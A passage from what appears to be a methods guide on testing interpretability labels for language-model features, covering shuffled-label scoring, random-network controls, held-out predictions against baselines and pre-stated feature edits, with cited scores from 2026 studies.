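**2. Shuffled labels.** She scores the label, then uses the same texts to score labels taken from other features, which roughly doubles the amount of scoring. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) did this for 49 features in GPT-2 Small. The average simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

A researcher should also find the best score possible without reading the label. In a set of published fuzzing tests, Chen found that texts that didn't activate a feature usually had more words marked than texts that did. A rule that only compared a text's number of marks with the number used in the non-activating texts had an accuracy of 0.969, while language models that read the labels had 0.838. Chen did not find that this had changed any published rankings of features.

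Shuffling can't show which of two similar labels is right. "Spanish text" would easily beat "medical terms", but finding out whether the feature also responds to Portuguese requires Portuguese examples.

**3. Random-network control.** She repeats the first two steps on an untrained network of the same design. This step can take the most computing time because she has to train a new alignment map or sparse autoencoder. According to Chen, two studies from 2026 found that sparse autoencoders with random feature directions, or trained on random networks, scored close to ordinary ones. A label can pass the shuffling test in a random network because it correctly describes when a feature is active, even though the network has learned nothing. For example, a feature might respond to Spanish just because Spanish uses distinctive words. The control still doesn't show which algorithm the trained network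 learned.

**4. Held-out predictions against a baseline.** A predictor forecasts new cases without an explanation, with the real explanation, and with a false one in the same style. *Predictive Credit* (2026) used this design to forecast how a change would affect the accuracy of small machine learning experiments. A language model's average error was 6.4 percentage points with only a plain description, 3.8 with a note explaining the true mechanism, and 8.2 with a note explaining a false one. The true note gave strong hints about the result, so the comparison mainly shows that the test can distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

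This test requires three sets of forecasts plus a run of the network for each case, and considerably more work if the predictors are people. For the translation feature, the researcher should choose sentences that the model mistranslates, since a predictor can guess the model's output on the rest. Good forecasts still don't establish the causal role, because some attention heads can be used to predict that a network follows a rule even though they suppress that rule.

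**5. A pre-stated edit.** She might predict, for example, that raising the translation feature in a French sentence will change "ground" to "sun" while the output stays in English. The edit takes little compute. The output score that Arad and colleagues use to find features suitable for steering needs one run of the model per feature. The controls take more, especially if she has to train both them and the edit.

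If the edit works only at strengths that never occur naturally, it shows that the edited component can control the behavior, but not that the model normally uses it that way. If the edit fails, the label may be wrong, or other components may have compensated.
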